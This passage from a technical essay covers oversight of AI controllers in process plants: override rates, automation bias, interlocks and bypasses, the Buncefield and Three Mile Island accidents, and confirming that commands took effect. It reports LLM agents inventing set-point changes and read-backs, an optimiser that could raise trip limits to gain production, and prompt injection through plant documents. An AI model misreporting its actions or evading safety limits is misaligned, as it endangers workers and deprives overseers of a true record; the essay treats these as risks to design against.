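Real overrides tend to cluster, and their rate varies. A change of feed or a failing pump can make operators override many actions in a few hours. Suppose one day in ten is disturbed, with an override rate of 8%, and the rate on other days is 1.33%. The average is still 2%, but stopping at seven overrides now causes about 24 stops a year instead of 1.3. Nearly all of them come on disturbed days, when operators are busiest and have the least time to take over. Some of these stops may be justified, since an AI controller that needs so much correction during disturbances may be bad at handling them. Engineers should set the threshold from the plant's own daily counts and compare disturbed days with earlier disturbed days.

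Crews override the AI at different rates. If two shifts override 0.5% of actions and the third overrides 5%, the average is 2%, and a change in the rota will look like a change in the AI controller. Boder has seen some operators turn advanced control off because they preferred to run the unit themselves, and others because their shift had missed the training. Comparing each crew with its own past removes most of this effect, but a usable baseline takes months to build because a crew with a 0.5% rate overrides only about one action every six shifts.

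Operators may also turn the AI controller off instead of correcting it. Boder says they tend to switch off an entire large controller when one part of it has a problem. Suppose operators override four of the reactor's first eight actions after midnight and then switch the AI controller off for the rest of the day. The day's count is four, well below seven, but at a normal override rate of 2%, four or more overrides in eight actions would happen by chance only about once in 95,000 such periods. The test has to use the number of actions the AI controller issued, and a switch-off should lead to an inquiry even if the count is low.

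### Why a low rate proves little

If operators override only bad actions, the override rate is the share of actions that are bad multiplied by the share of bad actions that operators catch. If 2.5% of actions are bad and operators catch 80% of them, the rate is 2%. If 10% are bad and operators catch only 20%, the rate is also 2%. An AI controller's bad actions can become four times as common with no change in the override rate if operators also become less watchful.

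Operators may well fail to override an AI controller when it is wrong, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Operators whose AI controller has run well for a year have seen far more than ten correct decisions on which to base their trust.

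Other experiments found less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and when such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. This is somewhat reassuring about control-room operators, who know their plant and are affected by the results. But the radiologists were experts too, so expertise alone is not enough protection.

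Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from theory. In the simplest case of its model, a human takeover is worth its cost only if the person's propensity to override exceeds a threshold:

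> threshold = cost of the human taking over ÷ (that cost + cost of the machine handing over)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two costs are equal and rises to 0.75 if the human's cost triples. Nobody has tested this in a chemical plant. Still, a plant that adds a two-minute form to every override should expect the override rate to fall even if the AI controller has not improved.

### Workload and lost skill

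In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested 204 students on a simulated air-traffic-control task. The automation resolved conflicts between aircraft for half of the students and only highlighted aircraft that might conflict for the other half. In both groups, it failed on six of 30 conflicts. Students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the ones it missed, but the share they resolved was not significantly different.

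Twelve seconds hardly matter in a reactor with a 15-minute process safety time, but the effect of workload is more worrying. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point, on a ten-point scale, that their workload rose above their own average. The figure for fatigue was 1.4. The evidence is mixed, though. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload. It also linked rising trust to slower responses, whereas in the new experiment students who trusted the automation more than usual caught more of its failures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, also describes the literature as inconclusive on whether workload and inexperience consistently worsen automation bias.

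Amazu and colleagues tested 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, in a setting closer to a real control room, a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling failure threatened to overheat the reactor while alarms flooded the screen. Participants whose system filtered out less important alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm less often, although those without the filter set the cooling closer to the written procedure. In the two easier scenarios, the filter made no significant difference to the error rate. If overload has the same effect on people supervising an AI controller, the override rate could fall during an upset because nobody has time to check the set-points.

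The evidence on lost manual skill is thinner. CISA warns of it but gives no measurements. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a review, distinguishes following a wrong recommendation from failing to act because the automation gave no warning, and draws its examples from medicine. The delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured appeared within three half-hour sessions, soon after the students had practised the task by hand, so it can't be skill lost over years and probably reflects reduced attention. Long-term skill loss in control rooms is plausible but poorly measured. It matters because operators who can no longer run the reactor by hand will be slower to notice a bad set-point and less able to take over after a stop. The obvious remedy is for each operator to run the process without the AI controller regularly, perhaps for one shift a month, and to record how well it goes.

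Engineers can also measure what share of bad actions operators catch. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes recording how often people correct errors that an experimenter has planted. Engineers can plant bad set-points in a training simulator, but nobody should send them to a live reactor. If operators correct 16 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, though with so few trials the true rate could be between about 56% and 94%. People are also more alert when they know they are being tested, so 80% is probably too high.

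### Stop automatically or call a review?

Existing practice leans towards reviewing overrides rather than using them to stop the AI automatically. Kern wants companies to use intervention counts to decide where to send their few control specialists. CISA recommends performance indicators for AI and regular meetings where operators, vendors and managers discuss them, but it doesn't suggest using overrides to trigger a return to conventional control. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) describes some of the history behind this caution: operators went back to old habits and disabled advanced control within months, and the software was unfairly blamed for some incidents.

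A review may not happen, just as Knight Capital's staff never acted on their e-mailed warnings. An automatic handover to the fallback doesn't depend on staff acting, and it is cheap. At the $2,000 per false stop assumed earlier, 1.3 false stops a year cost $2,600.

The share of stops that are justified depends heavily on how strongly overrides cluster. If the AI controller deteriorates twice a year and the trigger catches it both times, then with 1.3 false stops a year, about three stops in five are justified. With the 24 false stops a year that disturbances could cause, only one in 13 is justified, and operators would soon treat the trigger as a nuisance.

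Counting overrides can also change how operators behave. If seven overrides stop the AI controller and bring an engineer with questions, an operator who has already made six may hesitate to make another, even when it is needed. An operator who dislikes the controller can stop it by overriding seven harmless actions. Both effects are guesses, but hesitation is dangerous enough to plan for, and it would defeat the purpose of any legal duty of human oversight. Managers should never use the count to judge individual operators, and they shouldn't reward crews for a low override rate or a high service factor.

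Some sites avoid part of the problem by locking the limits, so that operators can do little except switch advanced control on or off. Boder says few plants do this, but it forces engineers to deal with the cause when operators turn the software off. Locking the limits would be a poor choice for an AI controller, because operators could no longer make the small corrections that protect the process, and engineers would lose the record of those corrections.

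Two safety overrides in a week should probably switch the reactor to its fallback automatically, since they are rare and each one means an operator saw a hazard. A high total override rate should probably start a review instead, with a deadline such as the end of the next day shift. Until then, the AI controller could set the coolant flow only within 5% of the fallback's value. If nobody completes the review in time, the fallback takes over.

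## What should the AI do when an interlock fails, is bypassed or trips?

An interlock's condition can trigger a response within seconds, whereas an override count takes hours or days to become convincing. In the example reactor, the program that supervises the AI controller must detect whether the 100 °C feed cut-off has tripped, whether its self-test has found a fault, whether someone has bypassed it, and whether it has failed to act when it should have. A one-way copy of the interlock's status signals covers the first three.

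### Four events

When the reactor reaches 100 °C and the feed valve closes, the protection has worked after control failed. The AI controller remains a possible cause until engineers rule it out. It is also badly prepared to control the reactor after the trip, because its training data contain few hours with the feed shut off. A model trained to save energy might respond to the falling temperature by cutting the coolant while the vessel still holds reacting material. The trip should therefore switch control of the coolant to the fallback automatically. The second edition of IEC 61511-1 normally requires the process to stay in its safe state until a reset, and only a person should be able to perform that reset.

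An interlock can fail a self-test while the process is running normally. For example, its thermometer might send a fault current while the reactor holds steady at 80 °C. The reactor is fine, but the feed cut-off may no longer work. A maintenance bypass leaves the same gap in protection, but technicians choose when it begins, so operators can prepare.

An interlock that doesn't act when it is needed is an emergency. For example, a separate thermometer may read above 100 °C while a flow meter shows that feed is still entering the vessel. If the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute, the plant has five minutes left, and increasing the coolant flow would take all five minutes to work. The backup therefore has to stop the feed pump, which it can do even if the feed valve is stuck.

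| Event | Protection | AI controller | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts correctly | Working | Off until engineers find the cause | Feed shut off, coolant running |
| Fails its self-test | Doubtful or missing | Off, unless the interlock guards against something the AI controller cannot cause | Runs with temporary protection, or shuts down |
| Bypassed for maintenance | Missing for a planned time | Off before the bypass begins, with the same exception | Runs with temporary protection, or shuts down |
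| Fails to act when needed | Missing during an emergency | Off at once | Emergency shutdown by other equipment |

A self-test cannot find every fault. The second edition requires the self-tests of programmable safety devices to cover at least 60% of dangerous failures, so up to 40% may remain for technicians to find at the next full test. A healthy status signal is therefore weaker evidence than a fault signal.

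### Why the interlock must be independent

If the interlock and the AI controller shared a thermometer that stuck at 80 °C, a single fault would cause the overheating and disable the protection against it. If the thermometer sticks 0.02 times a year and always causes overheating before anyone notices, there will be 0.02 accidents a year. A separate interlock that fails one time in a hundred would reduce this to 0.0002. The second edition forbids such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The monitor can still read the interlock's thermometer to compare it with the AI controller's, provided the connection is one-way.

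Shared software creates the same problem, because one crash, faulty update or overloaded network can disable both. IEC (2003) also required an assessment to show that certain programmable safety controllers used no artificial intelligence. The rule applied to controllers chosen because of their past use for functions at the second of the four integrity levels, and the 2016 edition kept it.

Koelemij's rule that an AI system must not change trip settings also has a practical reason. An optimiser that loses production with every trip could improve its results by raising the interlock's limit from 100 °C to 105 °C. It would need only write access and a goal that rewards production, so this could happen without a fault or an attack. If the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, the change would cut the time the interlock has to work from 5 minutes to 2.5.

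A language-model agent that can file maintenance requests also has indirect write access, because it might ask for a bypass and a busy technician might grant it. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that attackers could insert instructions into the plant documents such an agent reads. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) give their agents no way to bypass the 11 protective functions of a simulated plant.

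### Demands and failures

A demand is an occasion on which the process reaches the interlock's limit. The basic relation is:

> hazardous events per year = demands on the interlock per year × its probability of failure on demand

One demand a year and a probability of 0.01, the figure calculated earlier for a single thermometer, give 0.01 events a year, or one in a century. Engineers usually lower the probability by adding sensors or testing more often, but an AI controller can change the number of demands.

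Suppose the reactor has 55 disturbances a year, and each raises the temperature by 5 °C on average. If the rises follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one exceeds *x* °C is e^(−x/5). When the reactor runs at 80 °C, a rise of 20 °C causes a demand, so there are 55 × e^(−4), or about one, a year. The AI controller then finds that the reactor produces more at 85 °C, so it supplies slightly less coolant. A rise of 15 °C is now enough to cause a demand, and the number of demands grows to 55 × e^(−3), or about 2.7, a year.

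No protection has failed and no alarm has reported a fault, but the relation now gives 0.027 accidents a year. That is an overestimate if technicians test the interlock only once a year, because a thermometer with 0.02 dangerous failures a year can't cause more than 0.02 accidents a year if technicians repair it after each one. The risk has still grown, and the interlock now acts more often than engineers normally assume when they rate one.

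Running closer to the limit also weakens the other stop conditions. With the flow trigger described earlier, a reactor that loses coolant at 80 °C peaks at 96 °C. At 85 °C, it would peak at 101 °C, so a fault that used to cause a handover would now trip the process.

Koelemij describes a more deliberate version, in which a manipulated AI system moves set-points in small steps. Each step is plausible by itself, but together they bring the process closer to hazardous operation without causing an immediate trip. Fixed limits on the operating temperature, held outside the AI controller, would prevent both versions.

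Running closer to a limit is not always more dangerous, though. If the AI controller also halved the average disturbance to 2.5 °C, the reactor at 85 °C would have 55 × e^(−6) demands per year, or about one every seven years, which is fewer than under conventional control at 80 °C. This is the standard economic argument for advanced control, and it is sound for everyday disturbances. It is much weaker for rare ones such as a coolant pump failure, after which the reactor heats up just as fast however smoothly the AI controller had been running it.

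### Repeated trips

The safety analysis for an interlock assumes a demand rate, which a plant can check by counting demands. The second edition requires plants to monitor the demand rate on each protective function, as well as the causes of demands and false trips. With an AI controller, a mismatch between the counted and assumed rates should also trigger an automatic response.

Every trip switches control to the fallback. After a second trip within three months, the AI controller could also stay off until engineers have compared the actual trip rate with the assumed one. If the true rate is one a year, as assumed, two trips will occur within three months of each other by chance about once every four or five years. If the rate has risen to four a year, the first such pair will occur after about eight months of running, on average.

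Eight months is a long time to wait for enough trips, so the plant should also count near misses. In the example, the temperature passes 90 °C about seven times a year when the reactor runs at 80 °C and about 20 times a year when it runs at 85 °C. That difference would probably show within a few months. The cumulative sum used for overrides works for these counts too.

Engineers need to sort trips by cause before they blame the AI controller. A thermometer that reads too high can trip a reactor that is running normally, and such a trip is not evidence about how well the AI controls the reactor. A pump failure counts as a demand on the interlock even though the AI controller did not cause it, because the accident rate depends on demands from every source. If pump failures alone reach the assumed demand rate, the plant has to fix the pumps or improve the interlock. Until it does, it cannot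 accommodate an AI controller that adds more demands.

### What a day without the interlock costs

During a bypass, the probability of failure on demand is 1. With one demand a year, a 24-hour bypass adds 1/365, or about 0.0027, expected events. That is over a quarter of the 0.01 expected in a normal year, so four days of bypass would more than double the year's risk. A bypass that someone forgets for 30 days adds 0.08, eight times the normal yearly figure.

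Short bypasses for testing add much less risk, about 0.0001 events a year for a one-hour test. If technicians skip an annual test to avoid the bypass, the thermometer goes two years without a check and its average probability of failure doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. That adds 0.01 events a year, nearly a hundred times the risk of the test.

### What IEC 61511 requires

The standard allows a plant to run temporarily without an interlock under certain conditions. Kenexis explains in its podcast that when a self-test finds a fault, the plant can either shut down or keep running under compensating measures while technicians fix the device within the repair time used in the reliability calculations. A compensating measure temporarily replaces the lost protection.

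The rules for bypasses are more detailed. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, quotes the main clauses of the 2016 edition:

- The plant may continue only if a hazard analysis has determined that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough.
- Operators must know the longest time allowed in bypass, and what to do before and during it and before removing it.
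- Key locks, passwords or similar means must prevent unauthorised use. A note suggests time limits and a cap on the number of simultaneous bypasses.

The edition also requires every bypass to be authorised and logged. The 2003 edition already required bypass switches to have locks or passwords, and the operator to be alerted to any bypass.

In the example reactor, the compensating measure could be an operator who only watches a separate thermometer, with an alarm at 90 °C and a switch that stops the feed pump. At 2 °C a minute, the reactor takes ten minutes to get from the alarm to the danger point. If the operator stops the feed in time nine times out of ten, the risk added by a 24-hour bypass falls from 0.0027 to 0.00027. The AI controller can't be the compensating measure, however well it performs, because its own errors are among the causes of overheating.

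Removing a bypass can immediately trip the process if the interlock's thermometer still reads above its limit, perhaps because a technician has not finished calibrating it. Elliott recommends software that prevents these trips. He is a marketing director at Schneider Electric, which sells such software, but the precaution is sensible whoever supplies it. The AI should resume control only after technicians have removed the bypass and checked that the interlock works.

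### Stop the AI controller or narrow its limits?

None of these bypass clauses mentions AI controllers, so whoever runs a plant has to decide whether to stop one automatically during a bypass. The argument for stopping it is that only temporary protection, instead of the interlock, would keep a bad set-point from causing an accident. Stopping it would cause little disruption. Four 24-hour bypasses a year would put the reactor on its fallback for about 1% of the year, and operators could make the change calmly before maintenance began.

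The argument against handing over to conventional control during a bypass is that it may be worse at holding the temperature. If the AI controller causes one demand on the interlock in seven years and conventional control causes one a year, handing over multiplies the risk by seven while the plant has least protection. But it is hard to establish that the AI controller's rate is that low. Three years without a demand would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one a year.

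A compromise is to leave the AI controller in charge within narrower limits that fixed logic enforces. For instance, the plant could reduce the feed by 20%, so that the reaction gives off about 20% less heat. After a loss of coolant, the reactor would then take 19 minutes to reach the danger point instead of 15. The plant could also require enough coolant flow to keep the reactor at 75 °C, which by the earlier formula cuts demands from one a year to 0.37. Cooling much further would let unreacted feed build up, so reducing the feed is the safer of the two. Both measures make a bypass safer, but they work equally well with the fallback in control, so they aren't a reason to keep the AI controller running.

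Automatic handover to the fallback therefore seems the better default when the AI controller's commands can cause the hazard that the interlock guards against. A plant could enforce this by making the bypass key work only after the fallback has taken over. If the interlock protects a storage tank that the AI controller can't affect, stopping the AI controller achieves nothing. Keeping the AI controller on within the narrower limits is also defensible if tests have shown that the fallback holds the temperature less steadily. The operator stays at the pump switch whichever controller is running.

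The rule gives managers another reason not to reward crews for a high service factor. If every interlock test interrupts the AI controller, crews could postpone tests to keep it running.

### Buncefield

Nobody at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, knew that an interlock was missing. No AI was involved. The official account, *Buncefield*, is based on more than four years of investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major accident hazards as the Competent Authority.

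On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck, and the displayed level stopped rising although the tank was still filling. All three alarms depended on that gauge, so none could sound. The supervisors were used to relying on alarms to control filling.

The tank also had an independent high-level switch that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did not operate. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. The vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01, starting a fire that burned for five days. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday.

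The switch had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in its working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in or fall to a lower position that disabled the switch, which was in effect a bypass that nobody had authorised, logged or noticed.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Even if supervisors had caught 49 of every 50 failures before the tank was full, the switch would still have been needed about once a year, and a disabled switch fails every time. The Competent Authority found that the unreliable gauge had made the site depend more on the switch, which was often inoperable, and that managers had not examined the two problems together. Managers had also accepted known gaps, such as operating Tank 911, a busy petrol tank,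 without a high-level switch for at least nine months. Assuming a switch there would have been needed once a year, nine months without one corresponds to 0.75 expected overflows.

A frozen-value check, combined with a signal that the tank was filling, is the stop condition most likely to have prevented the explosion. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the pipeline's rate for part of that night, Tank 912 would take in 3% of its capacity in 20 minutes. A 20-minute limit on an unchanged reading would have stopped the delivery at 03:25, more than two hours before the overflow. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, but supervisors at Buncefield had no independent information about whether this pipeline was running or how fast. The check would therefore have needed a new signal from the pipeline's operators. It would also have needed to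 measure outflow to avoid false stops, because petrol leaving for road tankers could hold the level steady during a delivery.

A rule against filling any tank whose high-level switch was out of service could have prevented the delivery from starting. But it would have needed a sensor on the switch's lever, since the switch gave no sign of being disabled. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that keeps the lever from dropping below its working position. Preventing the mistake this way is simpler and better than detecting it. A limit on repeated gauge faults would also have stopped the filling of Tank 912 weeks earlier if software had counted the faults, because supervisors recorded only some of them.

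Any of these triggers would also have needed a working way to stop the petrol. The supervisors' screen had a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Apart from the high-level switch, the only ways to shut this pipeline in an emergency were a telephone call to another terminal and a manual call point on the neighbouring site. If an AI controller had been running the depot, taking away its authority at 03:25 would have left the petrol flowing.

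## What if the AI cannot confirm that its last command took effect?

If a supervisor at the Buncefield fuel depot had clicked the red stop button, the screen would presumably have registered the click while the petrol kept flowing. An AI controller faces a similar risk with every set-point it sends. When it controls coolant flow, for example, it chooses each setting on the assumption that the last one took effect, so a lost command or a stuck valve can make its next decision wrong too.

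### Five facts about one command

Suppose the AI controller in the example reactor raises the coolant set-point from 100 to 120 kg a minute. Five things then have to happen, and each can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

| Fact | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI controller sent the command | Its own log | The network lost the message |
| The conventional controller received it | A network acknowledgement | A limit check rejected the value |
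| The conventional controller accepted it | The set-point reads back as 120 | The valve is stuck |
| The valve carried it out | A position sensor on the valve | The pump has failed or a pipe is blocked |
| The process changed as expected | A flow meter, and the temperature of the water leaving the jacket | An instrument is faulty, or something else caused the change |

Software often merges the first three facts into a single "success". In OPC UA, the current generation of the OPC standards, a server normally replies to a write only after it has written the value to the device or found that it can't, according to the OPC Foundation's *5.11.4.1 Description*. When the server can only pass the value to an intermediate system and doesn't know whether the device received it, the OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write* provides a separate result code, Good_CompletesAsynchronously. A program that treats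 every code beginning with "Good" as proof of success will mistake this unconfirmed write for a confirmed one.

A server may also fail to return the special code, Good_CompletesAsynchronously, when it should. In *How obtain return false Good_CompletesAsynchronously of function writeAttribute*, Mike (2018) asked on a software supplier's forum how to make a server return it. Heikki Tahvanainen replied that the feature is not widely used in practice and that Mike would probably have to build his own test server. One forum answer is weak evidence, but a plant should still test what its own gateway returns when the device behind it is unplugged.

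A valve's position needs its own sensor. *Position Indication Circuitry*, a training text for nuclear-plant staff, describes four kinds. Limit switches and reed switches only indicate whether a valve is open or closed. A valve that normally works half open, like the one in the example, needs a sensor that measures travel, such as a potentiometer or an LVDT (a transformer whose output changes as its core moves).

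### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania mistook evidence that a valve had been commanded to close for evidence that it had closed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and pressure rose in the pipes that carried cooling water through the core. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

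Control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The President's Commission on the accident found that the same valve had stuck open a year earlier and that the plant had responded by adding an indicator light. But the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve.

The operators therefore didn't know that they were losing coolant. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank, which was high. They switched off the main coolant pumps when the pumps began to vibrate, and they cut back the emergency water to keep the pressurizer from filling completely. Without enough water to cover it, the core partly melted. The small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

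Both human decisions would have made some sense if the valve had been closed. An AI controller with the same false input would have had no better basis for its decisions and might have made them faster.

*Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records that the NRC's action plan after the accident required plants to show the position of these valves in the control room. Its *References and Guidance* lists one regulation on "direct indication" of valve position and another on indication of backup feedwater flow. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, evaluated a way to detect flow through the valves without relying on the command signal. Technicians attach acoustic sensors to the outside of a valve or its pipe, and steam rushing through makes far more noise than a closed valve does.

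Position sensors can also be wrong, but this seems uncommon. At the NRC's request, the Nuclear Safety Information Center searched plants' event reports for problems such as closed valves that appeared open, or the reverse. NRC staff reviewed the results and judged such events too rare to justify relying only on indication at the valve, according to NRC guidance based on a 1985 memo. Nuclear plants may test these sensors more strictly than a chemical plant tests the sensor on a coolant valve, so the finding may not fully apply there.

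### A verification rule for the reactor

A rule for confirming a command needs an expected result, a tolerance and a deadline. For the coolant set-point, the rule could be:

> confirmed if the measured flow comes within 3 kg a minute of the set-point in 60 seconds or less

The tolerance depends on how much the flow meter's reading normally varies. If the standard deviation is 1 kg a minute, a tolerance of 3 kg a minute will rarely reject a command that worked.

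The deadline depends on how quickly the control loop responds. Suppose the gap between measured flow and set-point shrinks exponentially, with a time constant of 15 seconds. After a set-point change from 100 to 120, the gap after *t* seconds is 20 × e^(−t/15), which falls to 3 after about 28 seconds. After a change from 100 to 200, the gap would take about 53 seconds to fall to 3, so a 60-second deadline covers every change the AI controller is likely to make.

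This test can confirm a small change that never happened. If the AI controller commands a flow of 102 while the valve is stuck at 100, the gap is only 2, so the command passes. This does little harm as long as the rule compares the flow with the set-point rather than with the previous flow. When the controller next commands 104, the gap grows to 4 and the rule detects the stuck valve.

The flow meter shows that water is moving, but the water could be leaking past the jacket through a bypass pipe instead of cooling the reactor. At 120 kg a minute, the temperature of the water leaving the jacket should fall from 35 °C to about 33.4 °C within a few minutes. If it stays at 35 °C, the extra water is probably not reaching the jacket. The reactor's own temperature is poor evidence because it would eventually fall by only about 0.8 °C, which is twice the usual error in the model's predictions and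 easy to confuse with the effect of a change in the feed.

When the flow misses the deadline, the program outside the AI controller should block its next command and find out where the chain broke.

| Finding after 60 seconds | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The set-point still reads 100, with no refusal in the log | The network lost the command | Send 120 once more, then switch to the fallback |
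| The set-point still reads 100, and the log shows a refusal | The value broke a limit, or an operator holds control | Do not resend; keep the present flow |
| The set-point reads 120, but the valve has not moved | A stuck valve or a failed drive | Stop the AI controller; cut the feed if the reactor is warming |
| The valve has opened, but the flow has not risen | A failed pump, a blocked pipe or a faulty flow meter | Stop the AI controller; start the spare pump, or cut the feed if the reactor is warming |

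If the valve is stuck, switching to the fallback isn't enough, because the fallback's fixed high flow needs the same valve. Early detection still helps. If the reactor is warming by 2 °C a minute when the command fails, the plant can cut the feed at 82 °C instead of waiting for the interlock to cut it at 100 °C.

The rule can also cause false stops. If one healthy command in a thousand misses the deadline, the reactor switches to its fallback unnecessarily about 35 times a year. Sending the same value again and waiting another minute would cut this to about one false stop in 29 years if the delays were independent, but a busy network or a sticky valve would delay both attempts. There is time for the extra minute. Two one-minute waits, one minute for switching and four for the coolant add up to 7 minutes. A reactor warming at 2 °C a minute would then peak at 94 °C, provided the valve works.

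### What read-back caught in a working plant

Joo and Kim used several of these checks at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, where their language-model agents changed set-points on a plant that dries and conditions air for a test chamber. It is a test plant, but it consists of commercial equipment that several research groups use daily.

The agents could write to the plant only through one piece of code, which they couldn't alter. For each command, it checked whether the run allowed that set-point, whether the value was in range and whether a person had written to the plant recently. It then applied limits on step size, hourly and cumulative change, and the time between changes. If the command passed, the code wrote the value, read it back and logged the result. It also logged refusals.

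In 14 live runs, the agents had to raise either the dew point or the temperature of the air into a target band. Joo and Kim let the agents change only one set-point per run but didn't tell them which, so they had to learn it from the refusals. The code refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen were for the wrong set-point, nine would have exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The agents still reached the target band in 12 runs, and every run ended with the original set-point restored and read back. Since no person sent the plant a command during any run, these results don't show how well the check for recent human commands works.

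The agents' own reports were much less reliable than the log. In at least four runs, they reported set-point changes that nobody had made. In one run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with read-back values. Twice it noticed that the set-point hadn't moved and attributed this to the plant.

The size of the problem depended on the model. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of about 750 billion parameters, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence from that turn. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which took fresh readings in every turn, the range was 4% to 19%. Joo and Kim conclude that the log, not the agent's account, must be the record of what happened. Fourteen runs on one plant can't establish how often agents invent actions, but even one invented read-back supports relying on the log.

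Reading back a set-point confirms that the code wrote the new value to the controller's memory, but not that the air or the reactor changed. In the Korean plant, the code could read back a new supply-air temperature set-point at once, but in the four successful temperature runs, the chamber took 57 to 65 minutes from the first command to reach its target band. The plant's operating journal also records that the drying unit can run an abnormal cycle while its status flag shows normal operation.

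In simulation, Vyas and colleagues tested agents that check their plans before acting. These checks don't confirm that a command took effect, so a plan can pass all of them and still fail because a valve sticks.

### Repeating a command

If an acknowledgement is missing, either the command never arrived or it arrived and the reply got lost. The sender can't tell which, so a retry may execute the command a second time.

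Suppose the AI controller moves the coolant valve directly and sends "close 10% more" when the valve is 50% open. The valve closes to 40%, but the reply gets lost. If the controller retries three times and each retry also takes effect, the valve ends up 10% open. If it had sent "set to 40%" instead, all four commands would have left the valve at 40%. Computer scientists call such a command idempotent, meaning that executing it several times has the same effect as executing it once.

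Even an absolute command can do damage if it arrives late. Suppose the AI controller sends "set valve to 60%" at 10:00 and gets no reply. An operator opens the valve to 80% at 10:01, and at 10:02 an automatic retry sets it back to 60%. Each command therefore needs an expiry time and a serial number. The conventional controller can then discard any command that has expired, that it has already executed, or that predates the operator's change.

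Engineers can often rewrite relative commands, such as "add 5 kg of catalyst", as totals. If the batch already contains 20 kg, "bring the total to 25 kg" is safe to repeat, provided that the conventional controller measures the amount added and keeps the count through a restart. A button that starts a stopped pump and stops a running one is worse, because a second press undoes the first. Separate "start" and "stop" commands avoid this.

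### Why the next action has to wait

An unconfirmed command becomes more dangerous when other actions depend on it. Suppose the AI controller is increasing production by 5%. It doubles the coolant flow to 200 kg a minute and then raises the feed. By the earlier heat calculation, the reactor should stay at about 80 °C, but if the coolant command had no effect, it settles near 83 °C. By the earlier formula for disturbances, the interlock would then have to act about 1.7 times a year instead of once. The controller should therefore raise the feed only after the flow meter has confirmed the increase in coolant. When reducing production, it has to lower the feed before the coolant.

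An AI controller that doesn't wait for confirmation can also keep issuing corrections before earlier ones take effect. While the valve is stuck, it might raise the set-point every 15 minutes, from 100 to 120, 140, 160 and 180, because the reactor isn't cooling. If the valve then frees itself, the flow jumps straight to 180, and the sudden cooling could let unreacted feed accumulate. Control engineers call a similar problem in ordinary loops windup.

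Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, show more generally why a controller can't judge its next command without knowing the state of the equipment. They asked language models whether to allow commands such as "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is acceptable when the light curtain (a safety sensor that detects people crossing a beam) is clear but not when it is blocked. The test contained 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. The cases in each pair had the same command but different machine states and opposite correct answers, and a model scored only if it got both right.

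Without the machine state, none of the four models could reliably distinguish the cases, even with the safety rules. With the state, the models scored 13, 11, 4 and 0 out of 15. When the researchers swapped the two states, the first three models reversed nearly the same number of answers, so they were responding to the values.

Simple accuracy would not have shown the failure. One model, when it saw only the text, refused every command and was right 66% of the time, because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe. Another allowed every command and was right 34% of the time, and neither model solved any of the pairs.

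The study is small. The researchers wrote the test themselves, ran nothing on real or simulated equipment, and used models with only 7 to 24 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably use the state better, but it would still fail without the state because no model can reliably give different answers to identical inputs.

For the reactor, the outcome of the last command is part of that state. If the plant has no confirmation that the coolant valve opened, neither a language model nor a fixed rule can establish that more feed is safe. Taukoor and colleagues tested only complete, up-to-date state values, not the stale ones a controller has after an unconfirmed command. They also warn that the state may change between the check and the execution. The controller that moves the valve should therefore run the final check immediately before it acts.

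### Commands in flight

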